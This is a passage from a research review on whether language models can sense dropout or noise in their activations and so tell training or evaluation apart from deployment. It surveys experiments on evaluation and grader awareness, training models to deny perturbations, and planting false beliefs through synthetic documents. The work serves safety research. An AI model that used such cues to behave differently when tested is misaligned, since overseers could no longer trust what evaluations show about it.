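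Researchers could settle the disagreement by giving each Olmo checkpoint both kinds of disturbance and asking about both in the same two formats. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining gives a model the information it needs to locate a disturbance, and that fine-tuning mostly affects whether the model reports it. Neither team's results show at which stage a model learns which word to use for what it detects.

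### Teaching a model what a perturbation means

Fine-tuning can directly teach a model to report a perturbation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained adapters on seven models to report injected concepts. Qwen 2.5 32B did best, with its detection rate on new concepts rising from 7.9% to 95.5%. It named the concept correctly 71.2% of the time and had no false alarms in trials without an injection. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

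Half of the training examples about injections contained an injected concept, and the correct answer named it. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one injected. An eighth contained a random Gaussian vector of the same length as a concept vector, and the last eighth contained no injection.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa list the random vectors among the negative examples, for which the model learned answers such as "No anomalies detected" and "My activation space appears normal." They explain that the model should deny an injection of noise because noise carries no meaning. Taken literally, some of these answers were false, since the researchers had changed the activations as much as when they injected a concept.

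After training, Gemma 2 9B denied an injection for 94% of random vectors, which this labelling counts as correct. These denials can't show whether the model detected the noise, because the training had taught it to call noise normal.

The labels may not fully explain the 94%. Gemma also answered "no" to almost all vectors extracted from the same concepts by a different method, principal component analysis, although those weren't labelled "normal" in training. It seems to have learned to recognise directions similar to its training vectors and to answer "no" to everything else. Izawa and colleagues saw similarly narrow learning when they trained models to report quantization. Training a second model without the noise examples would show how much the labels contributed.

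The effect of labels is clearer for injected concepts. Vectors for different concepts start in different directions, but in the trained Gemma they gradually turn towards a shared direction in the later layers. Adding that shared signal near the end of the network was enough to reproduce the model's usual detection rate. Without the adapter, Gemma transforms the vectors in a similarly regular way, but the result doesn't trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing process towards the answer "I detect an injected thought".

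This procedure doesn't depend on the answer being true. A developer who paired noise with the answer "I am being trained" could probably teach a model to give that answer too. A developer could also pair noise with "everything is normal", and the model would then deny a disturbance it might otherwise have reported. In both cases the model would learn what the noise means from the examples, not from anything it had worked out about dropout.

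A model can also learn to report perturbations without getting any better at resisting them. When injected vectors pushed Gemma towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question, it gave that answer 14.1% of the time before it learned to detect injections and 39.6% afterwards. The training may have damaged the model in other ways, so this doesn't show that detection itself makes a model easier to manipulate.

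Fonseca Rivera and Africa also mention "gradient awareness", a possible ability to detect weight updates and so to distinguish training from use. It would be easier to teach a model to report dropout than to report weight updates, because updates come only after the forward pass.

The adapters that taught Gemma to answer "My activation space appears normal" were trained with dropout of 0.05, which slightly disturbed Gemma's activations during training. Macar and colleagues trained theirs without dropout. The disturbance in Gemma was present in every training example, so it did not favor one answer over another. Still, on the examples with no injection, the model learned to call its activations normal while dropout was disturbing them.

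## Experiments on knowledge of training learned from written descriptions

A model trained without dropout will still have been trained on text saying that engineers switch dropout on for training and off afterwards. To treat noise in its activations as a sign of training, the model would have to apply this knowledge to itself when the prompt mentions neither dropout nor training. Experiments show that models can use written facts in this way when the cue is text. With dropout, the cue is a disturbance in the model's activations, which a document can describe but not reproduce.

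### Out-of-context reasoning

Berglund and colleagues count a model's use of a fact missing from the prompt as out-of-context reasoning only if recognizing the link between the prompt and the training document requires real understanding, and the model doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. For example, a model might label an item from a dataset more accurately because it was trained on a paper about that dataset. In-context learning, which is more familiar, uses facts or examples supplied in the prompt.

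Owain Evans, a co-author of that paper, describes a purer example in an interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. Researchers fine-tuned a model on documents that each contained a single pair of numbers, x and y, related by a rule such as y = 3x + 1. They then asked the model to state the rule, which no single document revealed. Evans had asked other alignment researchers whether models could do this kind of task, and for most of the experiments, those researchers wrongly predicted that the models would fail.

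The model in this experiment put into words a rule that was not written in any document, which gives some support to the idea that a model could name dropout unaided. But it had seen many examples of the rule, while a model trained without dropout has seen no examples of dropout.

### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description of a behaviour without seeing an example of it. They invented seven chatbots, each with a habit. For instance, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot. The test prompts named a chatbot and asked a question, without mentioning its habit.

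The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributes the difference to grading errors. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases raised the score to 17%. The fine-tuned model beat the original even when only a tenth of the examples were paraphrases. Larger models did better, mainly because they were better at acting on the descriptions, which even the smallest model could recall.

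In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two documents, one linking the company to Pangolin and one linking Pangolin to German. The best score was 9%.

Thousands of authors have described dropout in their own words, so real text about it already has the variety that these experiments had to create. To infer from noise that it is being trained, a model would still have to combine at least two written facts, that engineers use dropout in training and that it is the kind of network they use dropout on. GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, the models in these tests, are far weaker than current models, so their low scores are a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do. The findings that paraphrases help and that combining facts is difficult are more likely to apply to newer models.

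The team also tested how written knowledge affects reinforcement learning. They rewarded LLaMA-7B for writing positive film reviews, and about ten times as much for answering in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models first trained on documents that included some about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Models trained on the same documents without those about Pangolin never found the larger reward.

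After this training, the models also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots. The description had led them to try German, but the rewards then strengthened answering in German in general. This fits the argument that training doesn't tie a behaviour to a cue that is always present. If a model used written knowledge about dropout to find a rewarded behaviour, later training could likewise make that behaviour independent of dropout.

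### How a meaningless string acquires a meaning

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) came closer to the problem of an unlabelled cue in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on definitions of these aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, depending on whether it agreed with the answers.

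In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers to show which were right. The model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, so it had learned which text to learn from. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

One of the tags had come to work rather like the words "the following is true", although nobody had told the model what the tags meant. But in one test, definitions with a new tag worked even better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain. The effect also largely disappeared when a definition gave the person's name before the alias. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The order shouldn't be much of an obstacle with dropout, because people write both that training uses dropout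 and that dropout is a training method.

The tags got their meaning from what regularly appeared with them. A model could learn a meaning for dropout in the same way only if dropout was applied during its training, and more often with some kinds of text than with others.

### Synthetic documents and beliefs about AI

Researchers now mostly use synthetic document fine-tuning to study what models learn from written descriptions. They have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that treat some claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were pretraining text.

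Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to teach 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. A model trained on documents saying that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F relied on this when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most such beliefs survived a four-turn debate with another model, and also a system prompt telling the model that its fine-tuning had included something false. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

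Putting the claim in the prompt worked less well, because models gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that training models to accept such claims helped, but they still withstood challenges less well than models trained on documents about a single fact.

Engineers use dropout in training. This fact appears in a vast number of documents and contradicts nothing else a model has read, so there is little reason to doubt that a large model firmly believes it. It is less certain that the model applies this belief to itself.

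Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that models apply text about AI to themselves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such text, then told each model that it was an AI and gave it a choice between two actions, one of them harmful or deceptive.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, topics covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other topics |
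|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on the well-behaved examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Descriptions of what AI systems do can evidently influence what a model does as an AI. But the prompt told the model that it was an AI, so it did not have to work out that the descriptions applied to it, as Brad Pitt with amnesia would. The experiments also measured the models' behaviour rather than their beliefs about training.

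### Teaching a model to mark tests

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used documents to link a model's view of its situation to a visible response. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents they had generated about a fictional company whose X100 models add the section sign, §, to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.

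Training on the documents alone made the model use the sign on prompts it considered tests, but it also reasoned at length about whether to do so. To suppress that reasoning, the team added SFT and DPO on edited answers, which included the sign for benchmark questions and omitted it for ordinary conversations. The rates in the table therefore reflect training on these examples as well as on the documents.

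| Prompts | No system prompt | Told it is an X100 | Also told this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks using tools | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

When the team told the model in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, it used the sign less than 1% of the time on every dataset tested this way. The model had therefore linked the sign to the idea of evaluation, not only to the look of a multiple-choice question. However, it rarely used the sign on tool-using tasks, even when told that they were an evaluation.

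Donnelly and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one by Hua and colleagues, in which the cue was a particular fictional evaluation company. The earlier model treats any interaction with that company as a test and then adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that documents supporting one written cue had little effect on how models responded to different cues. Text about dropout might therefore not make a model treat Gaussian noise as a sign of training.

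### The gap between text and internal cues

All these experiments used cues that a document can display.

| Experiment | Cue |
|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | The name of a chatbot or company |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | A random string before a definition |
| Slocum and colleagues | A question or task related to the claim |
| Tice and colleagues | A statement that the model is an AI |
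| Donnelly and colleagues | Test-like questions, or a statement about evaluation |
| Dropout as a sign of training | Missing contributions inside the network |

Pretraining text contains many exam questions next to words such as "exam" and "benchmark", so a model can learn from it what a test looks like. But a model cannot learn from text what dropout does to its own activations, because reading about dropout does not set any of them to zero. Even if the text lists activations with a fifth of them missing, the model receives the list as tokens, and its own activations are the ones produced by reading a list of numbers.

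Fornasiere and colleagues note that earlier researchers had studied training awareness only as a text-classification task, for instance by asking whether a prompt belonged to the training data. A model could do very well on such a task without knowing what dropout in its activations meant.

The experiment by Donnelly and colleagues does not bridge this gap. Its documents tie the sign to something internal, the model's belief that someone is evaluating it, but the original Qwen model could already put that belief into words. It often remarked in its reasoning that a prompt looked like a test question, and the trained model tended to add the sign on the same prompts (rank correlation 0.42). The trained model showed no such tendency on prompts where the original model had remarked on the intent behind the request (−0.09). The training gave the model a new response to something it could already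 recognise and describe. To learn a response to dropout in this way, a model would first need a description of it.

People can sometimes recognise a sensation they have only read about. A patient who has read that a drug can cause tinnitus may recognise it the first time it happens, because the leaflet describes it as ringing and the patient has heard things ring. A model could recognise dropout from a written description in the same way if dropout resembled something it already had words for.

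Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put an explanation of the mechanism in the prompt and showed that text can at least affect how well a model reports an internal state. Their other results suggest that the explanation does not work by telling the model what the state is. When they replaced the explanation with meaningless filler text and asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in vague terms whether some concept seemed especially salient, it distinguished injected from clean trials 84% of the time. When the question described the injection correctly, the explanation lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

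### How a word could attach to an unlabelled state

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B partly matched "dropout" and "noise" to the right disturbance, so something must connect the words to the activations. The LawZero control labels help narrow down what that is, because some pairs that failed to reproduce the pattern are quite close in meaning to the real labels.

| Labels offered | How they might fit dropout and noise | Same pattern? |
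|---|---|---|
| Masking / Jitter | Technical synonyms | Yes |
| Blanking / Fuzzing | Removing something, blurring something | No |
| Suppression / Injection | Contributions suppressed, random numbers injected | No |
| Smooth / Rough | Noise makes values rougher | No |
| Dropout / Quantization | Only the first label names a disturbance used in the test | No |
| Jedi / Sith | No fit | No |

**Resemblance to damaged text.** Models read plenty of text with missing words, typing errors and scanning faults, often alongside comments about the damage. If dropout affected activations as missing words do, and Gaussian noise as garbled words do, a model could describe both using words learned from those comments. *Can LLMs Introspect?* offers some support, since its models could not reliably tell altered activations from altered text. The success of "masking" also fits, because it is the usual term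 for hiding words from a model during training.

But then "blanking" and "fuzzing" should also have worked. The resemblance is also doubtful because a missing word removes everything at one position in the text, whereas dropout removes some of the contributions at every position. Garbled text also normally makes the words that follow harder to predict, yet most of the LawZero models gave the second copy of a sentence a higher probability when it was disturbed. Researchers could test the idea directly by training a linear probe to distinguish text with missing words from text with typing errors, then applying the probe to intact text under dropout and noise.

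**A push towards related words.** A concept vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread". Dropout and Gaussian noise have no preferred direction, but they can still have a consistent effect, because most current models rescale the running total to a standard size before each block uses it. Suppose the entries of the total have an average square of s², and a disturbance with mean zero adds variance v. The average square becomes s² + v, so rescaling shrinks the original content by a factor of

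s / √(s² + v).

If v is a quarter of s², the factor is 0.89, so the original content is about 11% weaker on nearly every draw, even though the disturbance averages out to zero. Dropout and noise with the same total variance shrink it equally, so this effect alone can't distinguish them. But they can spread the disturbance over the activations differently, which could push the model in different directions.

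A push towards the general idea of removal or roughness should have shown up with Suppression/Injection or Smooth/Rough. The results fit better with a narrower push towards the technical vocabulary of machine learning, which includes "masking" and "jitter". Such a push would matter for training awareness because "dropout" often appears near "training" and "regularization", so it could make a model more likely to mention training without the model inferring anything about its situation. The Jacobian Lens, one of the tools Donnelly and colleagues used, estimates the words an activation makes more likely. Researchers could apply dropout to an ordinary prompt and use the lens to check whether words about training become more prominent.

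A disturbance might also simply make the model less certain, which would move its answers closer to an even split between the two options. This could explain why Qwen3-32B, which is strongly biased towards "dropout", output "noise" more often as the noise increased. It can't explain why the model also output "dropout" more often as the dropout rate increased.

**Unreported noise in training.** The developers may have used dropout without mentioning it. That would make the disturbance familiar to the model but wouldn't teach it the name. If dropout is on in every pass, it is on whether the text is about dropout or cooking, so the disturbance doesn't help predict the word "dropout". Dropout used only in fine-tuning could create a slight association if the fine-tuning conversations discussed machine learning more often than web pages do. The model would also need to learn a name for Gaussian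 noise, or work it out by elimination.

The control labels provide little evidence about this possibility, because learning the right names would not help a model with the labels "Jedi" and "Sith". The tests with examples in the prompt provide better evidence. Correct labels helped Qwen3-32B more than swapped ones, and the same was true of Google's Gemma 4 31B, though the effect was much weaker. For unreported noise to explain both results, two companies would probably have to have used it in training.

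The control labels are most useful for testing whether matches are coincidental. Of the 51 control pairs, 47 were not synonyms, and none of those matched. If random pairs matched more than about 6% of the time, the chance of at least one match among the 47 would have been above 95%. At a rate of 6%, two or more of eight models would match about 8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every pair could have revealed a match, but a strong preference for one label can prevent that. If only ten pairs were balanced enough to reveal a match, the rate could be as high as 26%, and two matches in eight models would be unsurprising. The two successful models also belong to the same family and may share an accidental alignment.

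The half-correct pairs raise a further doubt. A model that recognised dropout should choose "dropout" over "quantization" when the team applied dropout, and could choose "quantization" by elimination when the team added noise. The models did not show this pattern with Dropout/Quantization, or the equivalent pattern with Quantization/Noise. A strong preference for one label could have hidden the pattern. If it did not, the models' success depends on being offered a suitable word for each disturbance, which would not happen in training.

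Of these explanations, a link through technical vocabulary fits the labels best, because "masking" and "jitter" worked while looser descriptions failed. But it doesn't explain how the disturbance activates that vocabulary.

### Text that points the other way

Training text about dropout also includes newer papers that advise against it for single-pass pretraining, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, and accounts of researchers adding noise to models after training. Fornasiere and colleagues cite work that adds Gaussian noise to a model's weights to test whether the model is deliberately underperforming. A model trained on descriptions of this method might take noise as a sign that it is being tested. The LawZero paper, which describes researchers applying dropout to models that are not being trained, will also become training text.

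Models can learn to favour more reliable sources. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting claims about chatbots from two fictional news outlets. Other documents in the training data showed which outlet was right. The model adopted the more reliable outlet's claims 98% of the time when that outlet was always right, and 92% when it was right three quarters of the time. Pretraining text seldom includes documents that would show a model which sources are right about its own training.

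Old and new accounts of dropout don't strictly contradict each other. Engineers use dropout to train neural networks, but the developers of recent large language models mostly don't. A model has to know that it is a recent large language model to recognize that the second statement is the one that applies to it.

Researchers could use synthetic documents to test whether written knowledge affects how a model interprets an internal cue. They could train two copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about a fictional model family, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the developers use dropout at every training step. In the other, they never train with dropout, and researchers apply it only to finished models. Neither copy would see labelled examples of disturbed activations. The researchers would then apply dropout to both copies and ask each whether it was being trained.

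If the first copy answered yes more often, and the difference grew with the dropout rate, the text would have taught it to treat the disturbance as a sign of training. If both copies answered alike but could correctly explain in writing how their family uses dropout, they would not have connected the disturbance with the word "dropout". For now, researchers would have to rely mainly on the models' answers, because Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of tool for reading a model's activations and none could reliably predict when their model would mark a prompt as a test, even though the cues were obvious.

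## Evidence on what models learn about training from being trained

A model can learn from documents that engineers train with dropout. It might also learn things about training that no document states, from being trained. Controlled experiments show that fine-tuning can enable a model to describe its new habits, predict its own answers and recognise its own writing. Developers have also measured whether their newest models can distinguish training from use. The controlled experiments did not apply dropout or noise, but they show what kinds of fact a model can learn from training and how far it can extend them.

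### Describing a habit without having read about it

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models on examples of a habit without describing it, then asked them about it. In the simplest experiment, the examples were 288 choices between a safe and a risky option. *Interim Research Report*, which repeats the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 12B, quotes one in which Meme A will certainly get 100 likes, while Meme B will get either 1,000 or none. The model answers with a letter, and the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B. After training on risky answers, a model describes itself as risk-seeking, although no example asked it to describe itself.

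In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment and two others. In one of the other two, they trained a model to write insecure code and asked it how secure its code was. In the second, they trained a model to get a user to say a certain word without the model saying it first, and then asked the model which word that was.

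They also looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce these self-descriptions. They compared adapters on every layer with a single rank-1 adapter, which can only move one layer's output along one direction. Finally, they replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations.

| Trained habit | Model | Adapters on all layers | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | One steering vector |
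|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The percentages are the share of answers that matched the trained habit. One vector does almost as well as full fine-tuning, which is the main objection to calling this self-knowledge. A model's last layer scores each word by multiplying the final activations h by a list of numbers u that belongs to the word, and adding up the products. The preference for "risky" over "safe" is therefore (u_risky − u_safe) · h. If training adds a vector v to those activations, the preference changes by

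(u_risky − u_safe) · v,

whatever the question was. A vector of this kind would make a model choose risky options and also call itself risky, without the model consulting any information about its habits.

*Interim Research Report* gives some evidence for this explanation. In a Gemma model trained on safe choices, a single adapter learned to add nearly the same vector at every token. The vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "reduction" and away from "thrill". It affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, and removing the word "you" from the questions made little difference. But a vector the team trained directly worked at least as well on the choices, and most of the words closest to it were unrelated to safety. A direct push towards certain words is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

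In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey draws a different conclusion from similar results. He argues that models can report their trained habits partly through a mechanism like the one that lets them report injected concepts, since both cases involve an added vector. He also cites an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The model could then state those weights accurately, which a push towards one word can't easily explain.

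On either reading, the model can report the habit because training pushed its activations in a consistent direction that has a meaning. Dropout does not push activations in any such direction. A model trained on risky choices with dropout on would learn to take risks, and could probably say so, but nothing in those examples would lead it to say it had been trained with dropout.

The self-knowledge was also narrow. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions. Applying a risk vector to questions about code produced matching answers only 18% to 22% of the time, and applying an insecure-code vector to questions about risk did so only 10% to 11% of the time.

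### Habits that depend on a cue

If a model treated noise as a sign of training, its behaviour would depend on a cue. In the closest experiment, Betley and colleagues used a cue in the text instead. They trained models to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present, and found that the models could to some extent report having such a trigger.

*Interim Research Report* describes a failed attempt to reproduce this in Gemma 3 12B. The trained model learned to take risks only with the trigger, but the original Gemma, which had no trigger, claimed to have one at least as often. The team suggests that the earlier result may have been luck or that Gemma is too small. A commenter on the post suggests that the first version of the team's experiment, which taught the model to act safely whenever the trigger was absent, may also have taught it to deny having a trigger, because having one sounds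 unsafe. But the self-reports also failed in the team's second version, which was closer to the earlier experiment.

This model, at least, learned to respond to a cue without becoming able to report it. So if a model had somehow learned to respond to dropout, asking it about dropout might not reveal this.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked in *Looking Inward* whether a model knows things about itself that another model could not learn from the same data. They define a model as introspecting on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model given the same training data does not.

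Researchers asked models about their own hypothetical answers, such as what the second character of a reply would be, or whether the model would choose the short-term option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before fine-tuning, they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples. They tested the models on six datasets that were not used in this training, though the kinds of question were the same.

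| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The models' predictions also reflected their less likely answers, which the training had not shown them. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On a test like this, training reduced the average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points when Llama predicted itself, but only to 21.3 when another model predicted Llama.

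In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its answers changed, GPT-4o predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Its self-predictions had partly followed the change in its behaviour, although the fine-tuning included no new examples of self-prediction.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that produce the same gap without introspection. Binder and colleagues tested each pair in both directions, which rules out the possibility that one model is just more capable. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because each model still has the advantage of processing the prompt the same way when it predicts its answer as when it gives one.

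Binder and colleagues suggest much the same mechanism, in which the model may compute internally what it would say and then read off the second character. This would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a single forward pass can't produce a whole review.

If self-prediction works this way, it has little to do with detecting noise. A model could predict its own answers well by repeating its usual computation, without any information about whether something was disturbing that computation.

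The trained models also showed no consistent improvement on other tests of self-knowledge and situational awareness, except for one task that resembled the training. GPT-4o did slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer (76.5% against 74.5%).

### Recognising one's own writing

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether the chat model could recognize its own writing, a skill that its developer, Meta, had probably not set out to teach. They showed the model a text and asked whether the model had written it. The model succeeded if it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's text for the same task. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

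| Text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of CNN articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Summaries and facts drawn from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of laws, Reddit posts and other texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model's result on the Wikipedia texts could be chance, but the other three are unlikely to be. Ackerman and Panickssery also found little sign that the model relied on how predictable each text was. They argue that it recognises its own style because it was exposed to its own outputs during post-training, which the base model never had.

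That explanation is plausible but not proved. In another test, the model saw two texts and had to choose its own. It could often tell its writing from that of other chat models, but this ability largely disappeared when the researchers cut all the texts to the same length. The model could have been using its remaining ability to recognise the style of chatbots in general. Ackerman and Panickssery consider this overlap in style natural, because developers train chat models in similar ways.

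In the two-text test, the base model's own texts were longer than the human ones. The model detected the difference in length but attributed the longer text to someone else, so on two of the datasets it did worse when it could use length than when it couldn't. A model that detected dropout could similarly misinterpret it, for instance as a sign of an experiment.

Chat training may have corrected this mistake by showing the model which text is its own, since the chat format marks the assistant's turns and the model learns to write them. Dropout comes with no such marker. The comparison with dropout is also limited because a model processes its own writing both in reinforcement learning and in ordinary use, so recognising that writing wouldn't help it distinguish between the two.

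Ackerman and Panickssery also used a single vector, which they computed by subtracting a model's activations on human texts from its activations on its own texts. When they added the vector to the activations around the middle of the network, the model claimed to have written every text, and when they subtracted it, the model denied having written any. Applying the vector only while the model read a text also changed its judgement. These results show that the vector affects how the model judges authorship, but also that such judgements are easy to alter from outside.

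### Telling tests from real use

The stages task in the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early measure of evaluation awareness. In one part, a model reads a text and has to say whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment. Because the model is told what to look for, the task measures whether it can make the distinction when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted.

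Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied which cues models rely on. They asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify 200 prompts from that task, along with mathematics problems and real conversations, and to explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial details, such as multiple-choice options and mock websites. In models of around 12 billion, this share was about 60%, and roughly another 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the question.

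A model's explanation may not match what determined its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token contributed to the classification in two Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. Rewriting the prompts to remove the telltale features changed the classification in 48% of cases on average. Much of what these models use to classify prompts is therefore in the text itself, though all of them are far smaller than the best current models.

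Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the activations of larger models, including Qwen3-32B, which partly identified dropout and noise in the LawZero tests. Their probe was the average difference in activations between 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They measured how well it separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test.

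In all six models, the probe at the best layer correctly ranked a random test question and a random real conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing the best layer somewhat inflates this result, and some layers of the Olmo models scored below chance. However, a control with random directions suggested that the separation was specific to evaluation.

The models' answers rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 honesty questions and used another model to classify whether each answer showed any awareness of a test.

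| Stage of training | Olmo 3 7B, answers showing awareness | Olmo 3 32B, answers showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training for reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of these cases were weak or ambiguous. The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the base models. Its performance clearly improved after SFT and changed little after that. But the prompts it scored as most test-like were mostly not the ones where the model mentioned a test. In four of the six models, the probe's scores correlated with these mentions no more strongly than scores from a random direction did.

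The base models must have learned the distinction from text. A model can't learn directly from being tested or from serving users, because neither changes its weights. It learns about them from documents, from transcripts that developers include in later training, and from training tasks that resemble them. The growth at SFT could come from such tasks, or from learning the conversation format in which the test prompts appear.

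### Awareness of graders in Anthropic's models

The best evidence that models learn something about training while being trained comes from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's testing, describes an analysis of what the company calls grader awareness, in which the model represents, or reasons about, a grader that will score its work. The analysis used a somewhat different version of the model from the final one.

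Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool trained to put activations into words, to write short descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each coding transcript. Other models then judged whether the descriptions referred to a grader. Because the descriptions can contain made-up details, Anthropic also compared the activations with vectors for ideas such as "writing code in a training episode". The two methods gave broadly similar results.

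Awareness was rare in some coding environments and common in others, where it became more frequent as training went on. Most of it seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, and the model almost never mentioned it. Awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model. The company concludes that the model can distinguish training from deployment.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. When it suppressed the corresponding directions in the activations, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or announced that it was following instructions, but the content of its solutions changed little. This is evidence that awareness prompted by a cue can affect behaviour, though the evidence covers only small matters of presentation and cues other than noise.

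The Anthropic card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports a different pattern in the share of transcripts where Mythos 5.1 writes about a grader that the prompt hasn't mentioned. Most long agentic coding episodes, in which the model works through a task over many steps, already contained such reasoning at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate then stayed roughly constant. It was similar to Claude Opus 5's rate on the same tasks. In environments meant to train good conduct, the rate was only about 5% by the end of training.

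If the model already expected graders when reinforcement learning began, it must have learned this earlier, from text or from fine-tuning. But each point on Anthropic's graph is an average across a sixth of the training run, so the graph wouldn't show a quick rise in the first few steps. The two cards may also be compatible, because the June card mostly measures what the activations represent, while the September card counts what the model writes. The September analysis also separates long episodes from short ones, because episode length changed during training and has a large effect on the rate.

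### The cues in current models

Anthropic's cards give some idea of which features of a situation make a model suspect a test. For the June card, the company ran Mythos 5 through simulated scenarios and measured its awareness of being tested with probes, translated activations and a follow-up question about how artificial the scenario seemed. All three measures rose with how suspicious the scenario was. In one example, a pharmacy system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner with no pharmacist on duty, and the model called this a classic safety test.

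Scenarios built from real coding sessions raised the least suspicion. The probes scored them about the same as genuine sessions, but the other two measures still distinguished the two groups. The three measures agreed only weakly, so the size of the effect depends on which one is used. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

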